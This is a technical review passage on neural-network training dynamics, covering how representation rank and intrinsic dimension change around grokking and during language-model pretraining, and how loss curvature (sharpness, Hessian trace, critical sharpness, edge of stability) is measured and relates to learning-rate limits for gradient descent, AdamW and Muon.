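A network's representations may still be changing when it groks, which is a natural time to measure them. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* tests how misleading a measurement taken then can be. It uses the effective rank of the embedding matrix, computed from squared singular values. The rows of this matrix are the network's first representation of its input, so the result describes the linear dimension of that representation, not of later layers.

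In the main experiments, the researcher trained small multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have no attention, on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps. To make the networks grok at different speeds, the researcher held their weight norm at different multiples of a reference value. The researcher defined the onset of grokking as the first step with 90% test accuracy, and counted compression as complete when the rank had fallen 90% of the way from its value at onset to its final level.

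Compression finished a median of 18,000 steps after the onset for addition and 17,000 for multiplication, about as long as the networks had taken to grok. At the onset, the networks that later compressed typically had three to five times their final rank. The table includes two such addition networks and the medians from a second experiment, which used ordinary weight decay instead of a fixed norm.

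| Training set-up | Rank at grokking | Final rank |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, norm at 1.00 times the reference | 46 | 42 |
| Addition, norm at 1.05 times the reference | 48 | 12 |
| Addition, ordinary weight decay | 37 | 18 |
| Multiplication, ordinary weight decay | 35 | 18 |
| Parity, ordinary weight decay | 23 | 3 |

The first two networks look almost the same at the onset of grokking, but the first never fully generalised and barely compressed, while the second ended with a rank of 12. Comparing settings only at the onset would miss this difference.

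The final value also needs checking because, in some networks with low weight decay, the rank settled at about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later as the weight norm doubled. The audit procedure therefore records the onset and end of compression separately, sets aside networks that generalised only partly, and checks that the final level has stopped changing. If a run is too short to show this, the result is inconclusive.

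Network design affects how misleading an early reading is. One comparison added only layer normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state, to a transformer. It measured the share of the total compression that was complete at grokking:

$$\text{share} = \frac{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{grok}}}{r_{\text{start}} - r_{\text{final}}}$$

The share of the rank's total drop that had occurred by grokking fell from 0.87 to 0.25. If the rank starts at 50 and ends at 10, a share of 0.87 puts the rank at grokking at $50 - 0.87 \times 40 \approx 15$, or 1.5 times the final value. A share of 0.25 puts it at 40, or four times the final value. The comparison used few seeds, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. In a larger experiment with transformers, the reading at grokking was too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5.

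Mehendale and Chopra found a much shorter delay. In their transformers, the rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%. The fall began around 1,900 steps before that point, but in 28 of 29 networks test accuracy had already passed 10% by then. They timed the steepest part of the fall rather than its end, and they used a different matrix and no layer normalisation. The two results are therefore compatible, since compression can start during the jump in accuracy and take a long time to finish.

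The number of dimensions also depends on how researchers count them. Mehendale and Chopra removed the weakest directions of a weight matrix until accuracy dropped. In their MLPs, the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy fell from about 110 to 65 after grokking, but the number needed to keep the network's outputs within 10% of their original values stayed at about 122. The network had become more confident, so larger disturbances left its answers unchanged.

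### Gradual change before the jump

Accuracy can change suddenly even when the representations do not. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) divide a network into an encoder, which turns inputs into hidden states, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns those states into answers. They measure the encoder by its critical dimension, which they find by projecting the last hidden states onto random subspaces of different sizes. The critical dimension is the smallest size at which the classes remain linearly separable at least half the time, so a lower value means the classes are easier to separate.

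Despite its name, the critical dimension is closer to a probe than to TwoNN, because it requires labels and measures how well the states separate known classes.

Chou and colleagues tracked the critical dimension in networks that learned modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations. The dimension was already falling before grokking began. The gradual change is clear on training examples, where roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall came before the onset, depending on the task and type of network. On test examples the range was 5% to 50%, so in some networks almost all of the fall came after grokking began.

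The readout helps explain why accuracy stayed low in the meantime, because a readout that fits the training examples too closely can hide an improvement in the hidden states. Before the onset, the readout's updates favoured the training examples over the test examples, and this bias faded as the networks generalised. The bias was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok.

These results leave open whether intrinsic dimension could reveal that improvement early. In *Less is More*, the TwoNN estimate rose while the networks were memorising, but in Chou and colleagues' experiments the critical dimension fell at that stage. The networks and data differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Computing both measures in the same runs would settle the question.

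The critical dimension can also show that some cases of delayed generalisation are less interesting than they look. *Omnigrok* produced grokking on images of handwritten digits by enlarging the initial weights more than fourfold and training on 1,000 of the 60,000 available images. When Chou and colleagues repeated this, the critical dimension rose and the accuracy of a linear probe fell before the late improvement, because training was at first making the representations worse. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, both the damage and the delay disappeared.

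### Dimension during language-model pretraining

Results from pretraining are less consistent. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, measured intrinsic dimension in three sizes of Pythia across its public checkpoints. They generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template with 12 slots, such as nationality, occupation and animal, and 50 possible words per slot. The TwoNN estimates for the last token's hidden states fell sharply before about step 1,000, and then the pattern of estimates across layers changed. Scores on a range of language tasks began to rise at around the same step.

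This coincidence does not show that the change in dimension reflects a new linguistic ability. The same transition appeared when the words of each sentence were in random order, and it came at about the same step in all three models, so it may reflect something else that happens early in every run. The fall and the rearrangement are also so close together that it is hard to say which one an alarm should detect.

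A second experiment gives better evidence that dimension captures something about meaning. Lee and colleagues reduced the number of free choices in their sentences by tying neighbouring slots together. A sentence has 12 free choices when all slots are independent, but only three when they are tied in groups of four. Tying the slots doesn't change how common each word is. In the trained models, sentences with more free choices had a higher intrinsic dimension in every layer.

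At the start of training, the intrinsic dimension was higher for the sets with more free choices, whether the words were in normal or random order. From about step 1,000, this difference largely vanished for scrambled sentences but remained for normal ones, settling at about 25. The model had evidently begun to treat the two kinds of text differently. The difference of 25 is far larger than the nine extra free choices, so the estimated dimension is not a count of free choices.

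These experiments also show that intrinsic and linear dimension don't always change together. Lee and colleagues measured linear dimension as the number of directions needed to cover 99% of the variance. In trained models, scrambling the words lowered the intrinsic dimension but raised the linear one. In seven of nine models, linear dimension rose with the size of the sentence sets after ordinary file compression, with rank correlations of at least 0.86. Intrinsic dimension showed no reliable relationship with compressed size. It is therefore worth recording both, even though Schulte and Rügamer found that a linear measure and a neighbour-based one rose and fell together across layers. Some of the disagreement may come from the 99% threshold, which counts many weak directions that have little effect on effective rank.

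In ordinary text, the dimension rises over pretraining as a whole. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) applied Gride, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours, to 20-token passages from books, Wikipedia and a mixed corpus. In Pythia-6.9B, the dimension increased in all layers during training, most in the middle ones. This need not contradict the early fall, which took less than 1% of the run's 143,000 steps.

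The finished models all had a clear peak in dimension. It usually began around layer 6 or 7 of 32, though in one of the five models it came much later. On scrambled text the dimension stayed low throughout, and untrained models had no peak. Probes trained on each layer were worse at recovering sentence length around the peak, while probes for word order and coherence came close to their best accuracy within it. A high dimension in these layers went with a richer representation of language. Schulte and Rügamer's results are a reason not to treat the height of the peak as an exact number of dimensions, but the difference between normal and scrambled text still needs an explanation.

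Models with a higher peak tended to predict text slightly better, with a rank correlation of $-0.46$ between the peak's height and the average loss ($p = 0.09$). Models whose peak started earlier also tended to have a lower loss, and this correlation was stronger ($0.65$, $p = 0.01$). But the 15 data points came from only five models, each measured on three corpora, so they are not independent. The models also differed in loss, so the correlations do not show that the peak adds information beyond the loss.

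The position of the peak can shift during training too. In *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, Cheng and Antonello (2024) divide a model's processing into two phases and report that the first takes up fewer layers as training continues. They also found that layers with a higher dimension better predicted people's brain activity during language processing. If the boundary between phases moves, a single layer's dimension may change because that layer now belongs to a different phase. Measuring every layer, or at least several, avoids misreading such a change.

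### Why the direction varies

The arithmetic networks and the language models need to retain different information. In modular addition, a network that memorises must distinguish each pair of numbers from every other pair, which takes two coordinates. The answer depends only on the sum, which takes one, so learning the rule ideally lets the last layer discard a dimension. Real estimates are higher because networks retain other variation, but they still fall when the network learns the rule.

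A model predicts text better when it keeps more information about the context, because the next word may depend on the topic, the tense, who is speaking and what happened several sentences earlier. A model that has only learned which words commonly follow each other doesn't need most of this information. As it learns to use more of the context, its hidden states can differ in more ways, so improvement can raise their intrinsic dimension.

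Both processes can occur in one network. Its early and middle layers may extract more features from the input while its last layer discards those that do not affect the answer. This fits the image classifiers, where the best results came with a high peak in the early layers and a low dimension in the last. Measuring the last layer of a classifier and the middle layer of a language model would therefore lead to opposite rules about how dimension relates to learning, even when both networks are learning well.

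Some of the conflict also comes from differences in method. Valeriani and colleagues, who studied transformers for proteins and images, found the most meaningful information in layers where the dimension was low. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their own results differ partly because the earlier study averaged the hidden states of all tokens and looked for meaning among nearest neighbours, while they used the last token and trained probes. They leave open when good performance requires a lower dimension and when it requires a higher one.

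Even a clear rise or fall in intrinsic dimension does not show what the model has learned. Suppose a model's hidden states vary with topic, tense and sentence length at one checkpoint, and with topic, tense and the speaker's mood at a later one. The dimension is three both times, although the model has lost one property and gained another. If it had also kept sentence length, the dimension would have risen to four, but learning to recognise sarcasm instead of mood could have caused the same rise. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation of their measurements, and Cheng and colleagues needed labelled probes to find out what the layers where dimension peaked represented.

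## How curvature is measured and what it says about training stability

Curvature describes the loss around a network's current parameters, whereas probes and intrinsic dimension describe its hidden states. It limits how large the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable.

For a function of one variable, curvature is the second derivative. A network with $p$ parameters has a second derivative for every pair of them, and together these form a $p \times p$ matrix, the Hessian $H$. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along one of those directions. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, and the Hessian trace is the sum of them all. Take the loss

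$$L(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(100x^2 + y^2), \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The loss surface is a long, narrow valley with steep walls in the $x$ direction and a gently sloping floor along $y$. Its sharpness is 100 and the trace of its Hessian is 101.

### Hessian-vector products

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has about 23 million parameters, so its Hessian has some $5 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take about two petabytes. Researchers therefore never write the matrix out. They compute its product with a chosen vector $v$, which takes two rounds of backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients:

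$$Hv = \nabla_\theta\big(\nabla_\theta L \cdot v\big)$$

Backpropagation first gives the gradient. Its dot product with $v$ is a single number, and differentiating that number gives $Hv$, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along $v$. In the valley, the gradient is $(100x, y)$, and its dot product with $v = (v_1, v_2)$ is $100xv_1 + yv_2$. The gradient of that is $(100v_1, v_2)$, which equals $Hv$. If $v$ has length one, $v^\top H v$ is the curvature in that direction.

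The memory needed for a Hessian-vector product grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. In *Hessian Surgery* (2026), each product took about five seconds for ResNet-50 with 128 images on an ordinary Apple processor. As with probes, the examples should stay the same at every checkpoint. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) draws its validation batches once and reuses them for every model and every random vector.

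The second round of backpropagation is an obstacle in large training runs. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* that fast attention code such as FlashAttention typically doesn't support second derivatives. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (2026) describes a way to compute $v^\top H v$ for several layers in one forward pass.

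### Finding the largest eigenvalues

Power iteration finds the sharpness by starting with a random vector, multiplying it by $H$, rescaling the result to length one and repeating. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the direction with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. In the valley, the curvature along a vector with equal $x$ and $y$ components is 50.5. After one multiplication, it is 99.99.

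Power iteration converges much more slowly when the largest eigenvalues are close. If they are 100 and 98, each multiplication reduces the unwanted component by only 2% relative to the wanted one, so halving it takes about 34 multiplications. The method also converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative.

The Lanczos algorithm uses every product with $H$, while power iteration keeps only the latest. It builds $m$ perpendicular directions from the vectors $v, Hv, H^2v, \dots, H^{m-1}v$. Within those directions, $H$ reduces to a small $m \times m$ matrix whose eigenvalues are easy to compute. The largest of these eigenvalues usually approximates the sharpness well after far fewer products than power iteration needs. In the two-dimensional valley, two directions give both eigenvalues exactly.

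Repeating the Lanczos algorithm from several random starting vectors estimates the distribution of all the Hessian's eigenvalues. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* applied this method to large image classifiers. In networks without batch normalisation (which rescales activations using batch statistics), a few large eigenvalues quickly separated from the rest, and much of the gradient lay along their eigenvectors.

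Earlier measurements on models of up to 10 billion parameters used only about 10 to 20 Lanczos steps, too few to resolve the small eigenvalues. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) ran Lanczos for far longer on a language model with 150 million parameters. They often found a group of large eigenvalues followed by a long tail of smaller ones. The vocabulary size determined how many eigenvalues were in the leading group, and most of that group came from the unembedding layer, which converts the last hidden state into a score for each token. A language model's sharpness may therefore mainly describe its output layer and miss changes elsewhere in the network.

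### The trace, layer by layer

Computing the trace from the eigenvalues would require all $p$ of them. Hutchinson's estimator uses random vectors instead. Draw a vector $z$ whose entries are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and compute

$$z^\top H z = \sum_i H_{ii} z_i^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} H_{ij} z_i z_j.$$

Every $z_i^2$ equals 1, so the diagonal terms add up to exactly the trace. The off-diagonal terms are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average to zero over many draws.

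In the valley, the off-diagonal entries are zero and any $z$ gives 101. If we turn the valley by 45 degrees, the eigenvalues stay the same but the Hessian becomes

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}50.5 & 49.5\\ 49.5 & 50.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Now $z = (1, 1)$ gives 200 and $z = (1, -1)$ gives 2. The average is still 101, but any single draw is off by 99. With $K$ draws, the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{2}{K}\Big(\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}^2 - \sum_i H_{ii}^2\Big).$$

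The relative error of the trace estimate is smaller when many eigenvalues contribute. For 100 equal positive eigenvalues and ten draws, it is at most 4.5%. The error can be very large when positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancel in the trace, because they do not cancel in the variance.

Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Layer-wise Hessian Trace for Monitoring Neural-network Training*, recover a separate trace for every layer from the same products. They draw one random vector $z$ for the whole network and compute $w = Hz$. For layer $\ell$, the estimate uses only the entries that belong to that layer:

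$$\hat T_\ell = z_\ell^\top w_\ell$$

The entries $w_\ell$ also contain contributions from other layers, but the random signs make these average to zero. With 50 layers and 10 random vectors, the method takes 10 Hessian-vector products instead of 500.

Those contributions still add noise, which the paper's variance formula omits because it uses only each layer's own block of the Hessian. Suppose that $x$ and $y$ in the turned valley are two layers with one parameter each. Each layer has a trace of 50.5, and its block has no off-diagonal terms, so the formula gives zero variance. But the estimate for each layer is 100 when $z = (1, 1)$ and 1 when $z = (1, -1)$. The single-product estimates are correct on average, though they can be noisier than the formula suggests.

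When a network uses the same weight more than once, code that measures curvature must combine those uses before it differentiates a second time. For example, if a weight $w$ appears twice and the loss is $w \times w$, the second derivative is 2. Treating the two uses as separate parameters $w_1$ and $w_2$ gives the loss $w_1 w_2$, whose second derivative with respect to either one is zero.

Bolshim and Kugaevskikh recommend five to ten random vectors for monitoring. In their tests on image classifiers, more vectors would have helped little, since most of the remaining error came from differences between batches. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) reports estimating the traces of all layers in a seven-billion-parameter model in under 40 seconds on one GPU, although only once and on a finished model. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*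 (2026) avoids second derivatives by computing the Fisher trace, a squared gradient norm on tokens sampled from the model.

Bolshim and Kugaevskikh used the layer traces to detect wrong labels in training data. They trained three types of image classifier on two datasets, with 25%, 40% or 60% label noise. For each combination of network and dataset, they used 20 runs with correct labels to establish how the trace normally develops. An alarm went off when the accumulated deviations from that course exceeded a threshold. It went off in 179 of 180 runs with noisy labels and in 16 of 120 runs with correct ones.

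The paper describes the result as detecting memorisation, but the timing makes that doubtful. At 60% noise, the alarm went off within the first few epochs of every run, even though the paper notes that networks do not consistently memorise the labels at that level. The trace was probably responding to the changed data itself. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25% noise, the alarm took 22 epochs on average, in runs of about 30. The experiment also did not compare the trace with validation loss or the gradient norm, and few developers of large models could afford 20 reference runs.

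### Why large steps become unstable

Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient from the parameters. In the original valley, one step changes the coordinates to

$$x \to (1 - 100\eta)\,x, \qquad y \to (1 - \eta)\,y.$$

A coordinate approaches the minimum only if its factor lies between $-1$ and $1$. For $x$ this requires $\eta < 0.02$. At a learning rate of 0.03 the factor is $-2$, so each step carries $x$ to the opposite wall of the valley, twice as far from the bottom. On any quadratic loss with positive curvature, gradient descent is stable only while

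$$\eta < \frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpness.

But exceeding this limit need not raise the loss immediately. At the point $(0.01, 1)$ the gradient is $(1, 1)$, and after one step the loss is

$$L(\theta - \eta g) = 0.505 - 2\eta + 50.5\eta^2.$$

The loss after one step exceeds its starting value of 0.505 only when $\eta$ is greater than $2/50.5 = 0.0396$, almost twice the stability limit. The starting point lies close to the valley floor, so progress along $y$ at first outweighs the growing error in $x$.

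### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues use the learning rate at which the loss starts to rise as a measure of curvature. If $\Delta\theta$ is the direction of the optimiser's next update, the critical learning rate is the smallest one at which that update would increase the loss:

$$\eta_c = \inf\{\eta > 0 : L(\theta - \eta\,\Delta\theta) > L(\theta)\}, \qquad \lambda_c = \frac{2}{\eta_c}$$

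The quantity $\lambda_c$ is the critical sharpness. At $(0.01, 1)$ it is 50.5, while the ordinary sharpness is 100.

Finding $\eta_c$ takes only forward passes, which compute the loss without a gradient. The search doubles a trial learning rate until the loss rises, or halves it until the loss falls, and then repeatedly bisects the remaining interval. In the valley, a search starting at 0.01 finds a lower loss at 0.01 and 0.02 and a higher one at 0.04. The midpoints 0.03, 0.035 and 0.0375 give a lower loss, which leaves the interval from 0.0375 to 0.04. The search stops when the two ends are within a sixteenth of each other and takes their average, 0.03875. This gives a critical sharpness of 51.6, close to the exact value of 50.5, after six forward passes plus the one that computes the current loss.

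Kalra and colleagues typically needed five or six passes per step because they started each search from the previous result. The search doesn't use second derivatives, so it also works with FlashAttention.

When the loss is close to quadratic and the update follows the gradient, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues:

$$\lambda_c \approx \frac{\sum_i c_i^2 \lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2}$$

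Here $c_i$ is the component of the gradient along eigenvector $i$. At $(0.01, 1)$ the two components are equal, so the average is $(100 + 1)/2 = 50.5$. Under these conditions, critical sharpness cannot exceed ordinary sharpness, and the two are equal only when the gradient points entirely along the sharpest direction. Kalra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the critical learning rate reached $40/\lambda_{\max}$, which makes critical sharpness a twentieth of ordinary sharpness.

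Critical sharpness can therefore change when only the gradient's direction changes. The table shows gradient descent in the valley, starting from $(0.01, 1)$ with a learning rate of 0.03.

| Step | $x$ | $y$ | Loss | Sharpness | Critical sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.505 | 100 | 50.5 |
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.970 | 0.490 | 100 | 81.1 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.941 | 0.523 | 100 | 94.8 |
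| 3 | −0.08 | 0.913 | 0.736 | 100 | 98.7 |

The Hessian stays the same, but critical sharpness almost doubles as the oscillation in $x$ grows and the gradient turns towards the steep direction. Ordinary sharpness shows from the start that the learning rate is too high, but critical sharpness passes the limit of $2/0.03 = 66.7$ only after one step.

Kalra and colleagues found a similar delay in a small image classifier trained on the full dataset at every step. Sharpness rose gradually, but critical sharpness stayed almost constant and then jumped to the stability limit. With smaller batches, both measures rose gradually from the start, so the delay may matter less in ordinary training.

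Some measures called sharpness take little compute but contain little information about curvature. *MONA* (2026), a paper on a new optimiser, reports how much the loss rises when the parameters move 0.001 along the gradient. For such a short move, the rise is approximately 0.001 times the gradient norm, plus half of $0.001^2$ times the curvature. The first reading in its language-model run was 0.000517. Even a curvature of 100 would account for only 0.00005 of that, so the measure may mostly reflect the gradient norm.

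### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

Unlike the valley's curvature, which is fixed, a network's curvature changes as it trains. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness in networks trained by full-batch gradient descent, which computes every gradient on the whole training set. They found that sharpness tended to keep rising as long as it was below $2/\eta$, a pattern they call progressive sharpening.

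The sharpness of a VGG image classifier rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6 when it was trained with a method that approximates infinitely small steps. Keeping sharpness below the stability limit for the whole run would have required a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. Training at a learning rate of 0.16, where the limit is 12.5, took 329 steps.

Cohen and colleagues trained a smaller network with a learning rate of 0.01, for which the limit, $2/\eta$, is 200. Once sharpness reached 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, as they do in the valley at a learning rate of 0.03. The oscillation was at first too small to affect the loss noticeably, but after about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic, training would have diverged, but here the loss began falling again, with frequent small rises, and sharpness stayed at or just above 200. This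 regime is called the edge of stability.

Research that Meterez and colleagues cite attributes the recovery to the third-order term of the loss, which describes how curvature varies from place to place. Suppose the valley's walls become less steep as $y$ changes, so that the loss contains a term $a(y)x^2/2$ with curvature $a(y)$. The slope of this term with respect to $y$ is $a'(y)x^2/2$, which becomes large when the oscillation in $x$ does. Gradient descent then moves $y$ towards places with lower curvature. The oscillation dies down, and sharpness can start rising again.

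The edge of stability makes some eigenvalues harder to compute. Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues after the largest also rose until they levelled off near $2/\eta$. The largest eigenvalues then lie close together, so power iteration converges slowly.

With cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, sharpness typically dropped near the end of training in these experiments. With two classes, the second derivative of this loss with respect to the network's score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability given to one class. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers this derivative from 0.09 to 0.0099. Sharpness can therefore fall late in training because the network has become more confident in answers it already gets right.

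Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening occurs, but it was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. They also do not claim that sharpness is connected to generalisation. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found that the Hessian trace did not predict how well their models performed on downstream tasks.

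### The limit for AdamW

Developers usually train language models with AdamW rather than plain gradient descent. AdamW averages recent gradients, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its gradients, and applies weight decay. The division changes which directions are effectively steep, so the curvature relevant to training stability is the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$, where $P$ is the diagonal matrix of those typical sizes.

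Kalra and colleagues derive the stability limit for a quadratic loss, assuming that $P$ changes slowly. Let $q_t$ be the distance from the equilibrium point along the sharpest preconditioned direction at step $t$, $\lambda$ the curvature in that direction, $\beta_1$ the share of the old average that AdamW keeps at each step and $\gamma$ the weight decay. Then

$$q_{t+1} = \big[1 - \eta\gamma + \beta_1 - \eta(1-\beta_1)\lambda\big]\,q_t - \beta_1(1-\eta\gamma)\,q_{t-1}.$$

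At the limit, $q$ changes sign at every step without growing or shrinking, so $q_{t+1} = -q_t$ and $q_{t-1} = -q_t$. Substituting these and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda_{\text{limit}} = \Big(\frac{2}{\eta} - \gamma\Big)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the fraction on the right equals 19. For a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, the AdamW limit is about 126,665, compared with 6,667 for plain gradient descent. Weight decay lowers the AdamW limit by only 1.9. Comparing an AdamW run's curvature with $2/\eta$, or the ordinary Hessian's sharpness with the AdamW limit, would therefore be badly misleading.

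The limit on curvature depends on the optimiser. Muon replaces each weight matrix's gradient with a matrix whose singular values are all approximately one. In *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a version without momentum on language models with 22 million to one billion parameters. Curvature along the update approached $2\rho/\eta$, where $\rho$ measures how much of the best possible first-order decrease in the loss remains when the update comes from a single batch. Curvature in the worst direction that Muon's geometry allows took longer to approach its limit of $2/\eta$.

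At the stability limit of plain gradient descent in one dimension, each step leaves the loss unchanged and exactly undoes the previous step. With Muon, successive updates partly opposed each other, but none fully reversed the one before.

The optimiser also affects measured curvature. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* that curvature along the updates was lower with Muon than with Adam, even though the updates had similar lengths. Two runs with different optimisers can therefore differ in measured curvature for reasons unrelated to what the models have learned.

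Briefly exceeding a limit can be useful. When Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate at a checkpoint in their two smaller models, the loss could rise at first but end lower than it would have without the change. An alarm for any update that would raise the loss would therefore flag some updates that help training.

### Whether language models train at the edge

Small batches complicate the analysis of sharpness because each batch has a slightly different loss surface. Cohen and colleagues observed that sharpness need not settle at any fixed value when training with small batches, and that smaller batches and higher learning rates lead to lower sharpness.

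Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested language models with up to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation and simulated further training. Real training remained stable, but the approximation always diverged eventually at any learning rate because the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. Along a direction with curvature $-1$, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the stationary point by $1 + \eta$, so a smaller learning rate only slows the divergence.

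After correction for the negative curvature, simulated training in one run stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times, so the actual rate was very close to the limit of stability. Most checkpoints gave similar results, but the effect disappeared when the learning rate was low enough, for instance after it had decayed, or when the batch size fell below a certain threshold.

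Meterez and colleagues disagree with Cai and colleagues about small batches. They varied both learning rate and batch size in their simulations and found that small-batch training was also close to instability. Sampling noise limited the learning rate at small batch sizes, while average curvature limited it at large ones. They argue that varying only the learning rate, as Cai and colleagues did, cannot separate these causes. The two groups also removed negative curvature in different ways, which may explain part of the disagreement. If Meterez and colleagues are right, a small-batch run may not tolerate a higher learning rate even when its measured sharpness is well below the full-batch limit.

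The same experiments show how quickly a curvature measurement can go out of date. Meterez and colleagues trained their 150-million-parameter model on quadratic approximations taken at different checkpoints and compared the drop in loss with that of the real run. The approximation taken halfway through training stayed within 10% of the real drop for at most 1.9% of the full run. The one taken at the 90% checkpoint stayed that close for between 8.4% and 10% of the full run, and 10% was the most the test could measure.

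### Curvature and the learning-rate schedule

In language-model training, the learning rate typically rises during a short warm-up and later decays, and the stability limit moves in the opposite direction. Cohen and colleagues showed how this affects curvature by training a network at a learning rate of 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off at the stability limit. They then cut the rate to 2/300, keeping the data and task the same. Sharpness immediately began to rise and stopped only when it reached the new limit.

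Kalra and colleagues found the same pattern in transformers with about 100 million parameters, trained with AdamW on web text. Preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant and rose again during decay. Critical sharpness changed in a similar way but had lower values.

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness in the public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. It fell rapidly early in pretraining, then rose through the rest of the four-trillion-token pretraining run. It also rose during mid-training, a shorter stage on 50 billion tokens of more carefully selected data. This extends the finding of progressive sharpening to a model of realistic size. The absolute values are approximate because, to save computation, they used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones, and because they had to rebuild AdamW's running averages,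 which were not public. They did this over 100 steps without updating the model, then averaged the critical learning rate over the next 100.

The steady rise in critical sharpness is what we would expect from the learning-rate schedule alone. The learning rate followed a cosine curve designed to reach a tenth of its peak after five trillion tokens, but pretraining stopped at four trillion, when the rate was about 19% of its peak. The stability limit had therefore risen more than fivefold since the end of warm-up. During mid-training the learning rate fell to zero, so the limit rose without bound. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, also improved steadily over this period, so a correlation between them and critical sharpness would mean little.

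Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, jumped from 25% to 58% at a single checkpoint during mid-training, but Kalra and colleagues describe only a continual rise in critical sharpness over this stage.

Learning-rate schedules can also cause sudden changes in curvature. *Dynamic estimation of slowly varying sequences* (2026) presents a method that tracks the Hessian trace with fewer Hessian-vector products by relying on the Hessian usually changing little from step to step. In a run that restarted its learning-rate schedule every 50 steps, the Hessian changed sharply at each restart. Such a jump could look like a transition in learning if the schedule isn't plotted alongside it.

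Dividing curvature by the current stability limit removes the most direct effect of the learning rate. In a run at the edge of stability, preconditioned sharpness divided by the AdamW limit should stay near one, whatever the model is learning. A stronger check is to start a second run from the same checkpoint with a constant learning rate. If curvature changes only in the run whose learning rate decays, the schedule caused the change.

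### Relative critical sharpness

Critical sharpness is more informative about learning when it involves two different losses. During fine-tuning, a model can lose abilities that it acquired in pretraining, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to mix some of the pretraining data into the new data. Kalra and colleagues used relative critical sharpness to estimate how much to include. They compute the update $\Delta\theta$ from the fine-tuning mixture but measure its effect on another loss $L_1$, such as the pretraining loss:

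$$\eta_c^{1\to2} = \inf\{\eta > 0 : L_1(\theta - \eta\,\Delta\theta) > L_1(\theta)\}, \qquad \lambda_c^{1\to2} = \frac{2}{\eta_c^{1\to2}}$$

A high value means that even a small step on the new data would raise the pretraining loss.

Such a value need not mean that the pretraining loss is highly curved. If $g_1$ and $H_1$ are the gradient and Hessian of $L_1$, then for a short step

$$\lambda_c^{1\to2} \approx \frac{\Delta\theta^\top H_1\,\Delta\theta}{\Delta\theta^\top g_1}.$$

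The denominator measures how far the update agrees with the direction that would reduce $L_1$. If the numerator is 10 and the denominator falls from 1 to 0.1 when the data mixture changes, the relative critical sharpness rises from 10 to 100, although the curvature along the update has not changed. If the denominator is negative, even the smallest step raises $L_1$. The measure therefore reflects both curvature and the conflict between two tasks, which suits this purpose but makes it a poor measure of curvature alone.

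Kalra and colleagues started from the pretrained OLMo-2 7B and mixed its web-based pretraining data with mathematics data in different proportions. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness for the pretraining data was about ten times higher than for the other tasks they tested. Adding pretraining data lowered it. When nearly all the data came from pretraining, the values for mathematics and MMLU rose. The values crossed at a pretraining share of about 0.7, where no single task restricted the learning rate much more than the others.

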